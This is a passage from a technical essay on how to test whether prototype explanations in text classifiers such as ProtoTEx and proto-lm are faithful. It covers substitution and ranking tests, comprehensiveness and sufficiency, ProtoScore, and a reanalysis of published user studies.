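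Suppose a prototype has a weight of 2 for class A and 0 for class B, and similarity is $\exp(-d^2)$, where $d$ is distance. An input lies 0.5 from the prototype and 0.8 from its nearest training text. Replacing the prototype with the text lowers the similarity from 0.78 to 0.53 and A's logit by 0.50. This flips the decision if A led B by 0.4 but not if A led by 2, even though the prototype's contribution falls by about a third in both cases. Developers should therefore report logit changes as well as flips.

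Anyone running this substitution test should also report the results separately for inputs whose explanations include the prototype. Most inputs are far from any given prototype, so their logits barely change whatever text is substituted for it. If a prototype appears in 20 of 1,000 explanations and the substitution flips 5 of those 20 decisions and no others, the flip rate is 0.5% over all inputs but 25% over the inputs where a user would see the text.

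Substituting random texts of the same class gives a baseline for the caption's result. If the caption changes the relevant logits by 0.05 on average and the random texts change them by 0.60, the caption represents the prototype well. If the caption changes them by 0.55, almost any text of that class would do as well. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) uses a control of this kind. It compares the accuracy lost by removing the concept vector its method assigned to an input with the accuracy lost by removing a random vector the method assigned elsewhere in the dataset.

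Reporting the average change rather than the maximum can change which caption looks better. If one caption changes every logit by 0.1, and another changes 1% of the logits by 5 and leaves the rest unchanged, the second has a lower average (0.05) but a much higher maximum (5). *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines how faithfulness criteria rank the same explanations differently, and describes each criterion by which comparisons it makes, how it assesses them and how it combines the assessments. For the substitution test, this means stating which inputs the developers used, whether they measured logit changes or flips, and whether they report an average or the worst case.

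Testing one prototype at a time shows which captions misrepresent their prototypes, but small errors can add up across prototypes, so a final run should substitute all the texts at once. The closest published result is the accuracy comparison by Koulogeorge and colleagues, but accuracy can stay the same even when individual predictions flip. If substituting all the texts flips few predictions, developers have little reason to use the texts only as labels. They could keep the substituted vectors, and the captions would then match exactly.

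A text can pass this test and still mislead readers about the prototype, because its encoding may leave out much of what they notice in the text. The result also applies only to inputs like the held-out ones.

### Agreement in ranking

A text may misstate how strongly a prototype responds but still correctly indicate which inputs it responds to. This happens, for example, when the gap between the text and the prototype is perpendicular to the directions in which inputs vary. Such a text does badly on the substitution test even though it ranks the inputs correctly.

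Developers can check whether a text represents its prototype by ranking the held-out inputs by distance from the prototype, ranking them again by distance from the text's encoding, and comparing the two lists. A correlation over the full lists usually overstates how well the text represents the prototype. Suppose half of the inputs belong to another class and lie far from both points. That half then comes last in both rankings, and the rank correlation is about 0.75 even if the two orders are unrelated within each half.

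The overlap among the nearest inputs is more informative, because those are the inputs whose explanations will probably include the text. If, out of 1,000 inputs, the 20 nearest the prototype and the 20 nearest the text have 15 in common, the text is a good guide to what the prototype responds to. Two random lists of 20 would share 0.4 inputs on average. The inputs that appear in only one list can show what the text leaves out. For example, if most of the inputs close to the prototype but far from the text mention prices, the text is missing the prices.

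If the classifier will process texts from another source, developers should repeat the comparison on those texts, because results from a single collection can be misleading, as they were for BERT's neurons.

### Editing the displayed text

These checks don't show which of a text's many properties the prototype reflects. To find out, developers can change one word at a time, encode the edited text and measure its distance from the prototype. Ming and colleagues used a similar search to shorten ProSeNet's prototypes, deleting words while keeping the encoding close. The invented numbers below show how developers could use edits to interpret a caption.

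| Text | Distance from the prototype |
|---|---|
| great food, slow service | 1.0 |
| great rooms, slow service | 1.1 |
| great food, rude service | 1.2 |
| great food, quick service | 2.6 |
| awful food, slow service | 2.2 |

Changing the food to rooms or the complaint from slowness to rudeness has little effect on the text's distance from the prototype. Removing either the praise or the complaint moves the text much farther away. The prototype therefore seems to respond to a contrast between praise and complaint, which a reader might not have guessed from the original caption.

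Replacing words is usually better than deleting them. Deletion can produce an odd sentence, and the oddness itself may change the encoder's output. It can also remove two properties at once. Deleting "slow" removes both the complaint and the reference to speed, whereas replacing it with "rude" keeps the complaint. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) describes the same difficulty with images, where masking part of a picture may not distinguish "cat body" from "striped pattern" because both descriptions cover the same pixels.

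Almost any edit to a text increases its distance from the prototype, so an increase alone doesn't show that the edited word mattered. If the text starts at distance $g$ and the edit moves its encoding by $\ell$ in an unrelated direction, the new distance is about $\sqrt{g^2 + \ell^2}$. When $g$ and $\ell$ are both 1, that is about 1.4. A distance of 1.9 would suggest that the word helped keep the text near this prototype in particular.

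Edits cannot reveal a feature that the caption lacks. They also help little with a text that failed the earlier checks, because they would mostly give information about that text's surroundings.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Xie and colleagues tested proto-lm's explanations by applying to its prototypes the two measures designed for highlighted words, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. To measure comprehensiveness, they removed the 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the prototypes most similar to each input by setting their class weights to zero. To measure sufficiency, they kept those prototypes and removed all the others.

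Let $\ell$ be the original logit of the predicted class $\hat c$, and $R$ the chosen set of prototypes. Because the logit is a plain sum, the definitions reduce to

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{j \in R} W_{\hat c,j}\,M_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = 1 - \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{j \in R} W_{\hat c,j}\,M_j .$$

If the chosen prototypes supply 3 points of a logit of 5, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.4. Each score is 1 minus the other, so high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are not separate signs of a good explanation here, although they are meant to be. With highlighted words, the two scores need not add up to 1, because a language model does not simply add up the effects of words.

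Across four tasks, comprehensiveness generally rose and sufficiency fell as the set of most similar prototypes grew. Removing the least similar prototypes changed the logit little, while keeping only the least similar ones lost much of it. Xie and colleagues took these trends as evidence of faithfulness. The trends do show that the most similar prototypes supply much of the logit.

Koulogeorge and colleagues are right to object that this experiment never involves the displayed text. The formulas for both measures contain only the class weights and the similarities to the prototype vectors, so changing the captions would not affect either measure.

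Sufficiency is also limited because it considers only the predicted class. The chosen prototypes may supply most of that class's logit without ensuring that it beats a rival class. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* illustrates the problem with an image classifier for two kinds of penguin. The explanation gives only the most active of five prototypes, which has a similarity of 8, so no other similarity can exceed 8. This doesn't guarantee the predicted class unless the explanation also includes some of the less active prototypes.

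### Measures for whole examples since 2025

In May 2025, Koulogeorge and colleagues called for a metric that could judge whole examples. ProtoScore, which appeared the following month, includes a measure that comes close, called Correctness. For models with a decoder, it decodes each prototype into an input, runs the model on that input, and checks whether the prediction matches those for the data points assigned to the prototype. The score is the proportion of matches. A text model without a decoder could use the nearest training text in place of the decoded input.

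Unlike comprehensiveness, this measure uses the example that people see. But it compares only predicted classes, so it is much less sensitive than the substitution test. On the two-class heartbeat recordings, three models had perfect Correctness scores even though none of their prototypes was close enough to a cluster's centre to count as representative. Monke and colleagues also assume that prototypes closely resemble real data and that built-in prototype explanations are complete accounts of the model's reasoning. Both assumptions need testing for text models that only label their prototypes.

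Other recent work concerns images. The software library for *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* implements 22 metrics for prototypes of image parts. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* describes an image classifier's features in words and notes that a sensible description may not reflect the evidence the model used. It concludes that widely accepted tests of whether textual explanations are faithful are still underdeveloped.

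### What the user studies measured

Das et al. and Xie et al. also tested their explanations on people. The ProtoTEx studies collected 540 responses about 20 test sentences. The model had misclassified half of the sentences, and participants knew that proportion. The explanation for each sentence consisted of the training sentences nearest to the five most influential prototypes.

In one task, participants judged whether the test sentence contained propaganda. They were right 59% of the time without an explanation and 44% of the time with random training sentences. When Das and colleagues counted only sentences the model had classified correctly, participants who saw the real explanation and the model's prediction were right 84% of the time. On the sentences it had misclassified, they were right 26% of the time, and those who saw only the explanation were right 38% of the time. The explanations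 thus seem to have drawn people towards the model's answer even when it was wrong.

In the other task, participants tried to predict the model's decision. The last row below is calculated from the published figures.

| | ProtoTEx's examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 50% | 43.3% |
| Unable to predict | 8% | 23.3% |
| Correct among those who made a prediction | 54% | 56% |

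ProtoTEx's examples did better than random examples only because fewer people said they had no idea. People who made a prediction were no more accurate than with random ones. Das and colleagues put the accuracy of random guessing at 40%, because one of the five possible answers was neutral, but somebody who guessed without ever choosing the neutral answer would score 50%.

Participants could also have reached 50% by ignoring the examples and giving their own opinion of the test sentence. Their accuracy without explanations was 59%, so they would have matched the model on about 59% of the sentences it got right and at most 41% of those it got wrong. The actual figures were 57% and 43%. This doesn't prove that they ignored the explanations, but it gives no reason to think they learned how the model worked from the examples.

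Xie and colleagues obtained much higher figures. They asked three crowd workers to predict proto-lm's decisions on 50 examples from each of two tasks, SST2 (whether a film review is positive) and QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question). They compared the texts of the five most similar prototypes with random prototypes and with three methods that mark important words in the input.

| Explanation | SST2 | QNLI |
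|---|---|---|
| Random prototypes | 42.3% | 48.7% |
| Guided Backprop | 78.0% | 88.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 84.7% | 84.3% |
| LIME | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| proto-lm's prototypes | 90.0% | 92.0% |

With about 150 answers per task, the lead over LIME is roughly four answers on SST2 and two or three on QNLI, which could easily be chance. The lead over random prototypes is too large to be chance, but random prototypes are a weak baseline. Guessing would have scored 50% on either task, so the random texts may have confused people.

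The prototype texts can help people without representing the vectors, because they reveal the predicted class. Proto-lm takes each prototype's caption only from that prototype's own class, and the prototypes most similar to an input will usually belong to the class the model predicts. Someone who sees five glowing film reviews can guess that the model predicted "positive", but they could guess this just as well from five other glowing reviews that lay far from the prototypes. Random prototypes don't help in this way because they come from both classes. ProtoTEx's texts probably reveal less than Proto-lm's, because 19 of its 20 prototypes stand for propaganda, so any explanation with five prototypes includes at least four of those.

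The tasks were also easy enough for people to do well without help. The best proto-lm models were right on 97.0% of SST2 inputs and 94.6% of QNLI inputs. If the 50 examples were typical, a worker who ignored the explanations and always gave the right answer would have predicted the model's answers better than the workers who saw the prototypes did.

### A control with mismatched texts

A fairer baseline would keep the class the same and change only how closely the text matches the prototype. One group of participants would see the nearest texts. Another would see texts of the same class, similar in length and equally well written, but with encodings far from the prototypes they supposedly describe. A third would see no explanation. Swapping the texts doesn't change any prediction, so a difference between the first two groups would have to come from the texts.

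If the mismatched texts help as much as the nearest ones, the benefit comes from the class or from general familiarity with the data. If the nearest texts help more, they convey more about the prototypes than their class. Researchers could also ask participants how convincing they find each explanation. Equal ratings for both kinds of text would show that people can't tell which texts represent their prototypes.

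The study should also change its question and ask participants to predict the model's decision on a slightly altered text. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies language models' explanations of their own answers, holds that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. In its test, an observer sees the model's answer to one question, with or without the explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a slightly altered question. In a prototype study, participants would see the decision and explanation for "great food but slow service" and predict the decision for "great food and quick service". Every participant would already know the original decision, so a caption that only reveals the class would add no information.

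This view conflicts with Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that better performance by users is not evidence of faithfulness. But the meaningless highlights in their example would be much less useful for predicting what happens after an edit, so asking users to predict that answers part of the objection. People may still predict well for reasons that have nothing to do with the prototypes, which the mismatched texts are meant to detect.

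Such a study needs more answers than the earlier ones collected. To reliably detect a difference between 90% and 85%, researchers would need about 700 answers in each group, and more if each participant answers many questions. They could use fewer by choosing prototypes whose nearest and mismatched texts give different results in the substitution test, since the choice of caption should matter most for those prototypes.
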